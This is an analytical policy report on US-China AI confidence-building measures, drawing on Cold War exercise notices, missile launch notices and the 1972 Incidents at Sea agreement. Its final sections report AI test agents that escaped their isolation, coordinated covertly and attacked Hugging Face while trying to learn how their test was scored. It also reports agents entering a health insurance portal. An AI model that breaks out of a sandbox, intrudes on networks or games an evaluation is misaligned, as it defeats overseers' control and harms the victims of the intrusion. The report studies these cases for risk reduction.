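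A government may disbelieve its rival's explanation even when it is true. In a text from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Chinese researchers also warn that AI-enabled cyber incidents could easily be mistaken for intentional escalation. Christopher LaRoche, whom The Straits Times quotes, wrote in November that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". In 1999 Washington told Beijing that the embassy bombing was a mistake caused by faulty target data, and the Chinese government rejected the explanation. The Russians found it easier to believe Armitage in September 2001 because they could see on television why American forces were on alert.

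The best evidence that an AI agent acted on its own is in the company's logs, but a state that had launched the attack could forge them and falsely claim that the agent had escaped. A denial is more credible if it includes details the victim can check on its own machines, such as the accounts the agent used, the times it was active, and the hour at which the company will shut it down. If the intrusion stops at that hour, that is some evidence for the sender's account, because an attacker who wanted to stay in the network would not have given up access so readily, though one who already had what it wanted might have. Including more detail also exposes more about the sender's systems, which is why Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

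Even if Beijing fully believed a warning about an escaped agent, it would learn little about the program behind the agent. A state with a crash program has as much reason as any other to prevent a war over an accident, so it might report an escape just as readily. In that case, the warning would not change Beijing's estimate of how likely it is that the other side has a crash program. The warning could even raise that estimate, because it would reveal that the other side has an agent capable of breaking into a hospital without help.

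Neither side would have used such a line during the Mythos affair, because the restricted release was deliberate and so met none of the proposed definitions of an incident. Chinese officials' questions were about American intentions, as was the fear that Milley tried to calm in 2020. The IAPS design excludes such questions to protect the channel from politics, so officials would have to wait for the next round of the AI dialogue to raise them.

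## Advance notice of military exercises, missile launches and large training runs

States give advance notice of activities that rivals could mistake for preparation for an attack, whereas they mostly use hotlines after something has gone wrong. European states have announced large military exercises to one another since 1975, and Washington and Moscow have announced all their long-range missile tests since 1988. Some researchers now want the United States and China to do the same for large training runs. A notice reveals more than most hotline messages because it commits the sender to a date and a size. It is also more useful, provided the other side can compare it with what happens.

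### From Helsinki to Vienna

An army on exercise calls up troops, moves tanks and tests its radios, which is also how it would prepare an invasion. Europeans had reason to worry about this after 1968, when the Soviet Union and its allies held a series of summer exercises in and around Czechoslovakia and then invaded it in August.

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Final Act* (1975), usually called the Helsinki Final Act, asked its 35 signatories to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. A notice was to give the exercise's general purpose, the states taking part, the type and strength of the forces, the area and the rough dates. Notification was on "a voluntary basis", and each host decided whether to invite observers, how many, and on what conditions. States whose territory extended beyond Europe were asked to announce only exercises within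 250 kilometres of a frontier with another European participant, which exempted exercises in most of the Soviet Union.

NATO governments did somewhat more than the text called for. In January 1976, a British minister told Parliament that they had announced seven exercises since the conference, including all those above 25,000 troops, according to Hansard (1976). The Soviet-led Warsaw Pact was much less willing to invite observers. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that it invited Western observers to nine exercises in 1987, more than in the previous ten years combined.

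New rules from a conference in Stockholm explain the jump. Delegates spent the first eighteen months arguing over whether to adopt declarations of principle, as Moscow wanted, or concrete steps, as NATO wanted. They reached agreement in September 1986, after the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection. The *Document of The Stockholm Conference* (U.S. Department of State, 1986) doubled the notice period to 42 days and lowered the threshold for notice to 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks. Hosts had to invite up to two observers from each state once an exercise reached 17,000 troops. The rules covered Soviet territory as far as the Urals.

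The Stockholm agreement also required every state to list, by November 15 each year, the following year's exercises that needed advance notice. A state could not hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops unless it was on that list, or one of more than 75,000 unless the state had told the others two years ahead. A state that wanted to use a very large exercise as cover for an attack would therefore have had to choose the year of the attack long in advance or break the rules openly.

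According to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which grew out of the Helsinki conference, states adopted the first Vienna Document in 1990 and built it on both earlier texts. The current version, the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011 on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2011), adds a yearly exchange of information about the forces themselves. It also sets the lowest notification threshold of the three texts, at 9,000 troops (Arms Control Association, *The Vienna Document*).

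| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops that require a notice | More than 25,000 | 13,000 | 9,000 |
| Days of notice | 21 | 42 | 42 |
| Observers | If the host chooses | Mandatory from 17,000 troops | Mandatory from 13,000 troops |
| Status | Voluntary | Politically binding | Politically binding |

"Politically binding" means that a government that fails to comply breaks its word to the other participants but does not break a treaty, and no court can hear the case. For a few years this was enough to secure compliance. Hansard (1989) records a British defence minister saying that Warsaw Pact exercises had complied with the Stockholm rules. The Soviet leadership was also trying to end the Cold War by then, so it is hard to know how much the notices contributed to the new calm.

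None of these thresholds would have required notice of Able Archer 83, because they were based on troops and tanks in the field and it was a headquarters exercise. Negotiators chose something that outsiders could count, but it was a poor measure of what frightened people most. A notification threshold for AI set in FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, the usual measure of a training run's size) could have the same flaw.

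### Snap exercises and split exercises

The Stockholm rules made an exception for exercises that commanders called without warning their own troops. A state had to give notice of these only when the troops set off, and had to invite observers only if the exercise lasted more than 72 hours. The exception is reasonable in itself, because an army testing how quickly its units can leave barracks cannot expect to surprise them if it has told 34 foreign governments six weeks ahead.

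The Vienna Document kept the exception, and Russia used it often. On February 26, 2014, President Vladimir Putin ordered a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia. The next day, armed men without insignia seized the parliament in Crimea. A notice sent at the start of such an exercise complies with the rule but gives neighbours no time to find out what the troops are for.

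States could also stay below the threshold by dividing an exercise. The Stockholm text counts troops together only if they train "under a single operational command", so a general staff could give each part its own commander. For the Zapad exercise of 2017, Russia and Belarus declared about 12,700 troops, just short of the 13,000 at which the Vienna Document requires observers. Western estimates were several times higher because they included other drills Russia held nearby at the same time, which Russia called separate. Better satellite pictures could not have settled the argument, because the two sides also disagreed about who commanded the troops.

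### Ukraine's request in February 2022

The Vienna Document also lets a state ask another to explain unusual military activity, and requires an answer within 48 hours. Ukraine invoked this provision on February 11, 2022, when Russia was massing troops near its borders. According to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine triggers risk reduction measure through OSCE*, Foreign Minister Dmytro Kuleba asked for the activity's purpose, precise location and end date, and for the units and equipment involved.

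Two days later Russia had not replied, and Kuleba called for a meeting with Russia and all other participants. The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Seeks Urgent Russia-OSCE Meeting Over Troop Buildup* (2022) reported that about 130,000 Russian troops were near the border by then. Russia eventually circulated a letter, but Ukraine rejected it as late and empty, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne. Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum* reported that Russian Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said Russia was not conducting any significant activity that it had to report under the document. Russia's chief delegate in Vienna told the state news agency TASS that his country also objected to making any decisions at the joint meeting Ukraine wanted. Ukraine's delegation complained to the OSCE that Russia stayed away on February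 16 and on February 18, six days before it invaded.

The procedure did not stop the invasion, and nobody could have expected it to, because it exists for states that want to correct a false impression. If Russia had been holding an exercise, it could easily have answered Kuleba's questions and let observers confirm the answers.

Russia's refusal was evidence that it might invade, but weaker evidence than it looks in hindsight. Ukraine had used the same procedure during an earlier buildup in April 2021. Russia ignored the recommendations that European Union members drew up, according to Ukrinform's *Russia demonstrates total disregard for OSCE principles*, but it did not invade that spring. Governments that remembered 2021 could therefore dismiss the 2022 refusal as Moscow's usual behavior. Satellites and intelligence services provided better evidence in 2022 by showing that the troops had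 brought what they would need for a real war.

### Missile launches

In 1980 a Soviet submarine fired four missiles in a test, and the American warning system calculated that one seemed to be heading for the United States. Officials held an emergency conference to assess the threat. Maloney (2024), in *Pursuing A Missile Pre-Launch Notification Agreement with China*, uses this case to explain why countries should give notice of missile launches. She cites estimates that American operators would have about two minutes to decide whether an apparent attack looked real enough to warrant advising the president on a nuclear response.

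The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other before launching a missile beyond their own territory towards the other country. The U.S. Department of State notes that this and other early agreements covered only some strategic missile launches. At the Moscow summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in May 1988, the two governments agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. They send these notices through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

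This agreement has lasted longer than most. Russia kept sending launch notices after it suspended New START, and TASS's *Russia, US notify each other on every ICBM launch* quotes the commander of Russia's missile forces confirming that both countries still send them.

Launch notices have probably lasted because they require little disclosure and are easy to check. The sender gives three facts, two of which the other side will detect anyway with its satellites and radars. Every launch counts, whatever its size, so a state cannot avoid giving notice by keeping a launch small or dividing it into parts. A launch is over in about half an hour, and the recipient then knows whether the notice was accurate.

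China takes part in such arrangements selectively. It signed a launch notification agreement with Russia in 2009 and extended it in 2020 for ten years. The agreement covers missiles with a range above 2,000 kilometres that fly towards the other country. China has no equivalent with the United States, but in September 2024 it gave Washington 24 hours' notice of a test into the Pacific, apparently its first there in more than thirty years. The United States did the same for one of its own tests that November. Maloney wants to make this practice a formal agreement and keep it separate from any limits on China's arsenal, since linking the two would probably cause both to fail. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) similarly calls the outlook for arms control with China poor but says smaller steps, such as these notices, are possible.

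### Proposals for notice of training runs

The training-run clause in Ruhl's AI version of the 1971 agreement follows that agreement's rule on missile launches. He suggested that notices could also cover the deployment of new military systems that use AI. He didn't say how large a run would have to be to require notice, how early the notice should arrive or what it should contain. He pointed out that a 2023 executive order already required American companies to notify their own government of such runs, but President Trump has since revoked that order.

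*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through a much more demanding case. The United States and China would each have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on chips covered by the agreement, and let the other side monitor it. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A jointly governed office would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if it found a discrepancy. Other countries that host the chips would also have to cooperate.

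Daley presents this as a way to find where an agreement would fail, not as a draft treaty. The agreement would not cap the size of any run, but its ban on undeclared runs and its monitoring go well beyond the launch notices agreed in 1988, under which one side only sends a message and the other watches for the launch.

The bargain depends on what both governments expect to happen if one of them gets ahead. According to Daley, they would want mutual warning if both expected development to continue, neither thought a small and temporary lead would produce a lasting monopoly, and both feared the consequences of an emergency response more than they valued secrecy. If a large enough lead could bring decisive and lasting power, the government that was behind would still want warnings, but the leader would have no reason to give them, because its rival could use them to decide when to speed up or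 attack.

This condition may not hold. Chinese developers have repeatedly come close to matching American ones within months, which suggests that small leads do not last. But politicians in Washington talk about winning, and Hendrycks and colleagues built their theory of sabotage on the possibility that whoever controls superintelligence gains a monopoly on power. The condition depends on what leaders believe, and their beliefs could change quickly. If AI systems took over most of the work of improving AI, a three-month lead might seem far more valuable than it does today, and a government might stop sending notices just when its rival most wanted them.

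### What a notice would contain

Nobody has published an agreed form for such a notice. The Stockholm form is a useful place to start, because it asks about the purpose of an exercise, the level of command, the forces, the area, the dates of each phase, and any link to other exercises. An AI version might look like this:

| Field | What the rival would learn | What the sender would expose |
|---|---|---|
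| Developer and name of the run | Whom to ask about it | Little, for a known company |
| General purpose | The official explanation, true or not | Product plans |
| Who ordered it and who pays | Whether the state is behind it | Government contracts |
| Start and end dates | When to expect a new model | Release schedule |
| Total computation, in FLOP | Whether the run is unusually large | Budget and, with the dates, the number of chips |
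| Region of the data centers | Which construction and power use it explains | Possible targets |
| New model, or continuation of an earlier one | Whether several small runs belong together | Research methods |
| Changes from the annual forecast | Whether the program has sped up | Delays and failures |

If the rival fears a crash program, the most important field in the notice is the one for who ordered and paid for the training run. A government could lie about this, but engineers, accountants and suppliers would know the truth, and some of them talk to foreign intelligence services. A lie about the run's purpose is harder to detect, because a model for drug research and a model for cyberwarfare may start out as the same model.

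Some fields in a notice reveal more together than separately. Suppose a notice announces a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP over 60 days. If each chip performs about 10^15 operations per second and the developer uses 40% of that capacity, an analyst can quickly calculate that the run needs about 145,000 chips. American officials would want this number for a Chinese developer because they could compare it with the chips that China has legally bought and look for signs of smuggling. A Chinese company that expected new export controls as a result would have a strong reason to withhold the notice or understate its run.

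A form could ask for ranges instead. A company might report a run "between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP" that begins in the second quarter. This would hide the number of chips fairly well, but a rival might then confuse an ordinary run with one ten times as large. A series of even vague notices also reveals how often a laboratory starts a new model. Daley warns that states must also consider what a rival could later use better AI to infer from stored data.

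### Reports to one's own government

Some developers already report large models to public authorities, so it may seem that governments need only forward the reports. The main rules work as follows:

| Rule | Threshold | What developers report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | That a model meets the threshold or will meet it, within two weeks of knowing | European Commission |
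| California's frontier AI law | 10^26 FLOP | Safety plans, a report at release, serious incidents | The public and a state emergency office |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | Safety plans, and incidents within 72 hours | The public and state officials |
| US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models that learn mainly from biological sequences | Planned and current training, security measures, test results | Commerce Department |

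The revoked American order came closest to advance notice, because it covered runs that companies were still planning. It also covered computing clusters with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 chips at 10^15 each. The European rule can lead to notice before training ends, because developers usually know in advance how much computation they have set aside. Under California's rules, most information is due when a company releases a model, after training has ended. China's rules on generative AI services have no computation threshold and depend instead on whether a company offers the service to the public.

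The reports that companies file with their own government do not inform a rival. Officials keep most of them confidential, and companies would be unlikely to submit their plans if they expected them to reach Beijing soon afterward. The US federal government may not see the reports either, because California and New York collect them for their own agencies. Foreign analysts can read what those states require companies to publish, but this material mostly covers safety precautions and tends to arrive late.

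The rules also do not cover the programs that rivals fear most. California cannot require the Pentagon to report a training run. The EU law exempts systems used purely for military or national security purposes, and it covers developers that put their models on the European market, which a Chinese or American crash program would not need to do.

A domestic reporting rule could even make a rival more suspicious. If every Chinese developer had to send its training schedule to a ministry in Beijing, American officials might conclude that the ministry was coordinating a national effort, and they would have no way to tell whether it was supervising the developers or directing them. Chinese officials could have drawn the same conclusion from the 2023 American order, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry.

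But governments need these reports before they can send reliable notices. Since Trump revoked the order, no federal law has required American companies to tell the government about planned training runs. If the two countries signed Ruhl's clause now, Chinese officials could probably get the information by asking, while American officials would depend on companies to volunteer it. If a company failed to report a run, the missed notice could look deliberate to Chinese officials.

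### How long a large run takes

The length of a training run determines how much warning a notice can give. At 40% utilization, a cluster of 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of the Nvidia chips that most developers used in 2023 and 2024, performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second. It reaches 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The same run would take more than nine months with 10,000 chips and less than three days with a million.

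A notice on the Stockholm schedule, sent 42 days before the start, would give the rival 71 days before the 29-day run was complete. If the developer were allowed to wait until the start to send notice, as with a snap exercise, the rival would have 29 days with the smaller cluster and three with the larger one. Three days is barely enough to translate the form, find someone who understands it and arrange a meeting. Daley similarly says that monitoring must detect a prohibited run before the developer has trained and copied the model.

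Researchers also keep finding ways to do more with less computation. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold reduction per year. If it falls threefold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A developer with the cluster of 100,000 chips could then reach today's capability in a little over three days and stay far below the old threshold.

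Negotiators could lower the threshold by two-thirds every year to keep it tied to a fixed level of capability. But many more companies would then cross it, and officials on both sides would have to read notices about models that no longer worried anyone. Negotiators could instead leave the threshold alone, on the grounds that a crash program would aim to beat the world's best models rather than match those of two years earlier. Such a program would probably use every chip it could get and easily pass 10^26.

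I think the second argument is mostly right for published methods, but it fails if the program has a secret one.

A developer that had privately made its training methods nine times as efficient could truthfully report a run of 10^26 FLOP and get a model that others would need 9 × 10^26 FLOP to match. Its rival would find the notice reassuring when it should be alarmed.

### Ways around a computation threshold

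A developer can stay under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP by splitting a training run. It can train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, save it, and later continue from the saved copy with another 9 × 10^25. The finished model has used 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, but neither run reaches 10^26. A general staff can split a military exercise in a similar way by giving each part its own commander. The remedy is to count all the compute that has gone into a model since its first version, and European and Californian law both count cumulatively. The developer could also spread one run over several sites or companies. Daley treats that as a problem of accounting and attribution, separate from finding a hidden cluster, because monitors might see every site and still not know that the work belonged together.

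In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards the attempts that succeed. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, and from outside this looks like answering customers. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP on initial training, 4 × 10^25 on attempts and 1 × 10^25 on updating the model with the results. The total is 1.3 × 10^26 if the attempts count, and 9 × 10^25 if they do not. California's definition includes reinforcement learning, but an agreement would also have to say whether the attempts count. Otherwise two honest developers could do the same work and only one would send a notice.

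Distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's answers, may take only a fraction of the computation used to train the large model. If the large model took 10^26 FLOP and the small one takes 5 × 10^24, the second run uses a twentieth of the threshold. This matters little if one company owns both models, since the first run would already have required a notice, but it matters more if the large model belongs to a rival, as in the American accusations against Chinese companies. A distilled model usually performs somewhat worse than its source, however, so distillation alone is a better way to catch up than to take a decisive lead.

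A model can often do better on a hard problem if it works on it for longer, and Daley notes that this can add new capabilities without a new training run. A model that uses 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) for each word fragment it writes needs roughly 4 × 10^11 FLOP per fragment, so it could write about 250 trillion fragments with 10^26 FLOP. A company might use that much computation to serve millions of ordinary customers, while a state might use it to run thousands of AI agents that design weapons or improve the next model. Neither would have to give notice, because no training run would be involved.

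Negotiators could require a separate notice when a developer devotes more than a set share of its chips to its own research. They would then need to agree on what counts as research, and monitors would have to distinguish agents working for the developer from agents working for paying customers, even though both may run on the same chips in the same hour.

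## Incidents at Sea and rules for encounters between AI systems

Notices of exercises and missile launches cover activities that governments plan well ahead. During the Cold War, American and Soviet crews also encountered each other without warning and had to guess what the other side meant to do. In 1972 the two governments agreed on how their ships and aircraft should behave in these encounters. The agreement required them to disclose very little about their plans, and each side could see for itself whether the other kept to the rules.

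### Collisions and mock attacks

In the 1950s most of the dangerous encounters took place in the air. American aircraft flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, to locate radars, and Soviet forces shot some of them down. More than a hundred airmen died in this phase, according to McKinney's (2019) review of David Winkler's history *Incidents at Sea*. The Soviet Union then built up its navy, starting with spy ships disguised as trawlers, which harassed American aircraft carriers. The spy ships carried no weapons, which limited how far a collision could escalate. By the late 1960s Soviet warships were harassing the carriers too.

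In 1967 Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan collided with an American destroyer, the USS Walker, which was trying to stop them from disrupting flight operations on a carrier. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes by another carrier, the USS Essex, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea on the next pass, killing the bomber's crew. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes how Soviet and American captains in those years played chicken, bumped hulls, shone searchlights into each other's bridges, and pointed weapons or targeting radars at each other. A mock attack looks like a real one until somebody fires, so a captain who found guns trained on his ship had very little time to decide whether to shoot first.

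The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Moscow accepted only in November 1970, and the delegations met in October 1971 and May 1972. McKinney writes that the Soviets apparently feared that their own young and inexperienced officers might rashly start a confrontation between the superpowers. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement on May 25, 1972, during President Nixon's visit to Moscow.

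### The rules of 1972

The agreement requires ships operating near each other to follow the international rules for preventing collisions and to stay "well clear". They must not hinder the other side's formations, or ships that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies. The agreement allows surveillance ships to follow and spy on a rival's fleet, but only at a safe distance and without "embarrassing or endangering the ships under surveillance" (quoted in Raynova 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex*).

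Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance between the two sides' ships and aircraft, but the Americans refused. Pedrozo thinks the Americans were right, and he warns that China would use a fixed distance as a first step towards ending American surveillance off its coast. Without a fixed distance, the meaning of "well clear" depends on a competent captain's judgment.

Ships in sight of each other must signal their manoeuvres using the international codes or other agreed signals. During the agreement's first year, the navies worked out a special set of signals so commanding officers could tell each other what they intended. Ships must also signal when they are exercising with submerged submarines. If either side plans an activity at sea that could endanger ships or aircraft, it normally gives three to five days' notice.

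Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. They may not launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights at their bridges. Pilots may not make mock attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them. In a protocol of May 1973, each side also promised not to make mock attacks on the other's civilian ships.

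### Complaints and the annual review

The navies handled complaints themselves. A navy that believed the other had broken a rule complained to the other's naval attaché, the officer who represents a navy at an embassy. Once a year, delegations led by naval officers met in Moscow or Washington to review the incidents. According to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016), Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel told the American delegation before the first review, in May 1973, to take no interest in secrets and to admit to themselves that the Russians could be right.

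The two navies kept the details of their reviews private. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler describes a stamp that restricted American papers for the reviews to American and Soviet readers. He also quotes an American diplomat who heard a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had violated the agreement and promise to punish the pilot. The admiral probably would not have said this in public.

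The reviews continued even when relations were bad. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy counted eight incidents involving the USS Harlan County, which was observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the navy considered postponing the review due to start in Moscow on May 12. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts how a legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against postponement. Cifrino warned that the Soviets might claim a breach and demand a new negotiation, and pointed out that the review was where the United States was supposed to complain about violations. The Americans went to Moscow but declined lavish social events outside the city to show their displeasure. In 1985 the Pentagon did postpone the review by six months, after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in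 East Germany.

Complaints could work quickly. In 1983 Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage of the Korean airliner. The United States protested through the agreed channel, and the harassment stopped. An American delegate told Winkler that the Soviet navy valued the agreement partly because direct dealings with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. The Soviet navy therefore had a reason to comply that had little to do with safety.

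### What the incident counts show

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. He takes these figures from an article by a retired American admiral and doesn't say what counted as an incident or how often the fleets met. Relations were also improving for other reasons, so the agreement may not explain the whole drop.

A later count is hard to reconcile with his. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, another review of Winkler's book, notes that Winkler lists over 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies. The book runs to 2016, so that averages about seven a year. At 40 a year, the American and Soviet navies alone would have passed 300 in less than eight years. Either the number kept falling steeply after 1974, or Winkler's list leaves out many smaller incidents.

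McKinney criticises Winkler for relying almost entirely on American sources, which leaves open whether Soviet officers thought the Americans were behaving better. I still think incidents fell substantially. John Lehman, Navy secretary under President Reagan and a hardliner on the Soviet Union, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean, and Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them.

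### The Black Sea collisions of 1988

On February 12, 1988, the USS Yorktown and USS Caron sailed through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea. The United States wanted to show that foreign warships could pass through peacefully without asking permission, a right known as innocent passage. Two Soviet frigates deliberately rammed the American ships.

The 1972 rules did not prevent this because they applied only on the high seas. Better signals would not have helped either, because each side knew what the other was doing and they disagreed about whether the American ships had a right to be there.

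The annual review proved more useful than the rules. At that summer's review, a Soviet admiral complained that such operations were "unnecessarily provocative". His American counterpart, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and later recommended that the United States back off. In September 1989 the two governments declared that all ships, including warships, have the right of innocent passage without notice or permission. McKinney sees an implicit bargain in which the Soviet Union recognised the right and the United States stopped making a show of exercising it.

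### The US-China agreement of 1998

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) in January 1998. American negotiators kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title to avoid suggesting another Cold War. The MMCA adopted many provisions of the 1972 agreement, including confidential annual consultations, but left out the special signals. The two countries filled that gap in 2014, when 21 Pacific navies reaffirmed a shared code of signals. That November, the two governments also signed a memorandum on safe encounters, which discourages mock attacks. They added rules for aircraft in 2015.

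On paper, the two countries now had most of what Washington and Moscow had, but confrontations continued. Serious ones had occurred from the start. In March 2001, a Chinese frigate ordered an American survey ship, the USNS Bowditch, to leave the waters it was working in in the Yellow Sea, and the collision near Hainan followed a week later. Officials held a special MMCA meeting about these incidents in September, five months after the collision. The American and Soviet navies had met within weeks of the Harlan County incidents.

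The main reason for the weaker record is probably the same kind of legal dispute that led to the Black Sea collisions, over what foreign militaries may do near a country's coast. China claims the right to restrict foreign military activity in its exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from its coast, while the United States treats surveillance there as lawful. Beijing therefore has as little interest in safety rules for American surveillance ships as it has in crisis lines. The Soviet Union wanted to sail and spy near other countries' coasts, so it benefited from the same freedoms the United States claimed.

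Many of the vessels that harassed American ships did not belong to China's navy. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels interfered with the USNS Impeccable, an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. Two were commercial cargo ships, which tried to snag the Impeccable's towed sonar cable and then stopped in front of the ship. Pedrozo points out that a navy-to-navy agreement would not have covered them. The cargo ships took direction from the government vessels nearby, but Beijing could still describe them as private.

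Another reason, according to Winkler, is that the MMCA is an agreement between defense ministries, whereas Warner and Gorshkov signed on behalf of their national leaders. China's central government has repeatedly ordered its ministry to break off military contacts. Winkler adds that each side now publicizes the other's bad behavior, so a Chinese admiral is unlikely to admit a pilot's mistake. An American admiral has said he believes that Chinese crews have orders to be aggressive. If he is right, many of these encounters are deliberate, and rules meant to prevent accidents will not stop them.

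Experts disagree about whether a stronger agreement would help. Winkler has suggested one signed at presidential level. Pedrozo opposed the idea in 2012, partly because he thought it would give China's navy a status it had not earned. That objection is weaker now, because China had no aircraft carrier in service when he wrote and now has three. His point about the disputed waters still holds. A 2012 study from the US National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS) attributed the 1972 agreement to fear of escalation, increasingly similar surveillance by both sides and improving relations. It concluded that these conditions were too weak between the United States and China, but that this might change in 10 to 15 years.

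### Rules for autonomous military vehicles

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, based partly on the 1972 accord, as a preliminary idea for discussion. It would cover military vehicles that can act without a human operator, especially at sea and in the air. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) explains that naval practice is a good place to start because warships have long had to act alone, out of reach of their governments, leaving other navies to guess whether a captain's actions reflected his orders. An autonomous vehicle without a radio link creates the same uncertainty, and nobody can recall it.

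Suppose an American drone boat loses its radio link while following a Chinese destroyer in the South China Sea. Under such an agreement, the United States might already have told China that it was sending autonomous boats to the area. The boat would keep clear of the destroyer and would not aim weapons at it. The two militaries could consult about anything unexpected, perhaps over a hotline. CNAS separately suggests that states mark autonomous vehicles with lights, paint or radio signals, and agree to keep them out of certain areas. The Chinese captain could see whether the boat was following the rules without examining its software, which CNAS considers a major advantage.

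"Well clear" is harder to program. A captain can judge from experience when he is embarrassing another ship, but a drone boat needs either a minimum distance or a trained model whose judgement is difficult to check. Setting a minimum distance would revive the fixed-distance approach that American negotiators rejected in the 1970s. A rival that learned the distance could also repeatedly sail just close enough to make the boat turn away.

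CNAS also suggests that countries could declare that their autonomous vehicles will not fire unless fired upon. If every country did this, no vehicle would fire first, as long as the sensors worked. If a boat's software mistook a signal flare for gunfire, the boat would respond by shooting at a crew that had not fired, and the crew would reasonably shoot back.

Markings depend on navies choosing to display them honestly. A rival may doubt a light that marks a vehicle as autonomous if the owner could use it to excuse a deliberate provocation. Even honest markings can mislead if a vehicle switches between remote control and autonomous operation. Keeping vehicles out of an area would be most useful in disputed waters, but states will be least willing to do it there, because withdrawing might weaken their claims.

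Rules also fail when breaking them brings a large enough military advantage. Early in the twentieth century, governments tried to make submarines obey the old rules on attacking merchant ships. Submarines had to surface to comply, which exposed them to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed in the First World War. An autonomous incidents agreement would therefore be most useful in peacetime, when both sides want to avoid a clash. The idea has drawn some interest in China. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, then a senior colonel in the Chinese military, cited the 1972 agreement when he called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI.

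### Agents in other people's networks

AI agents have already caused incidents on computer networks. The most serious was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an American company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents, which were supposed to be isolated from the outside world. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

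Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, but OpenAI took a week to trace it to its own agents, and METR did not publish its report until August 26. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

Suppose the agents had attacked ModelScope, a similar platform run by the Chinese company Alibaba. Chinese investigators would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders active over a weekend on a platform where Chinese developers keep their models. If they traced the intruders to OpenAI, they would have noticed that the company also works for the Pentagon. For a week after the attack, the US government could have truthfully said it knew nothing about it, but the Chinese government would have had little reason to believe that. The true explanation, that software had broken in to find out how a test was scored, would have sounded made up.

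An intrusion that breaks nothing can be just as alarming. In June 2026 AI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. If agents from a Chinese developer entered a portal of the American Medicare program, which covers older and disabled people, US officials would probably suspect espionage, because health records can help an intelligence service find people to recruit or blackmail. In 2015 they blamed China for stealing personnel records on about 21.5 million people. They would have to decide whether this was another such theft or a commercial agent that had strayed, and the first hours of network records might look much the same in either case.

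The naval rules do not transfer easily to AI agents that intrude on foreign networks. They govern how ships behave where both have a right to be, but a foreign AI agent has no right to be inside a hospital's network. A rule requiring considerate behaviour there would seem to permit the intrusion. The closest equivalent to the high seas is the public internet, where agents working for different companies can lawfully meet, trade and read the same pages. Governments could reasonably agree that agents there should identify themselves and not probe each other's defences.

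Governments would need rules that keep agents out of private networks, and a procedure for when one gets in anyway. They could require developers to run hacking tests only on isolated machines, with someone on duty, even at weekends, who can shut the tests down. If an agent escaped, the developer would preserve the records, and its government would pass on details that the victim could check. But the victim could not watch the tests, so it would have to take it partly on trust that the rules were being followed, whereas a crew at sea can see where the other ship's guns are pointing.

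### The proposed AI Risk and Incident Dialogue

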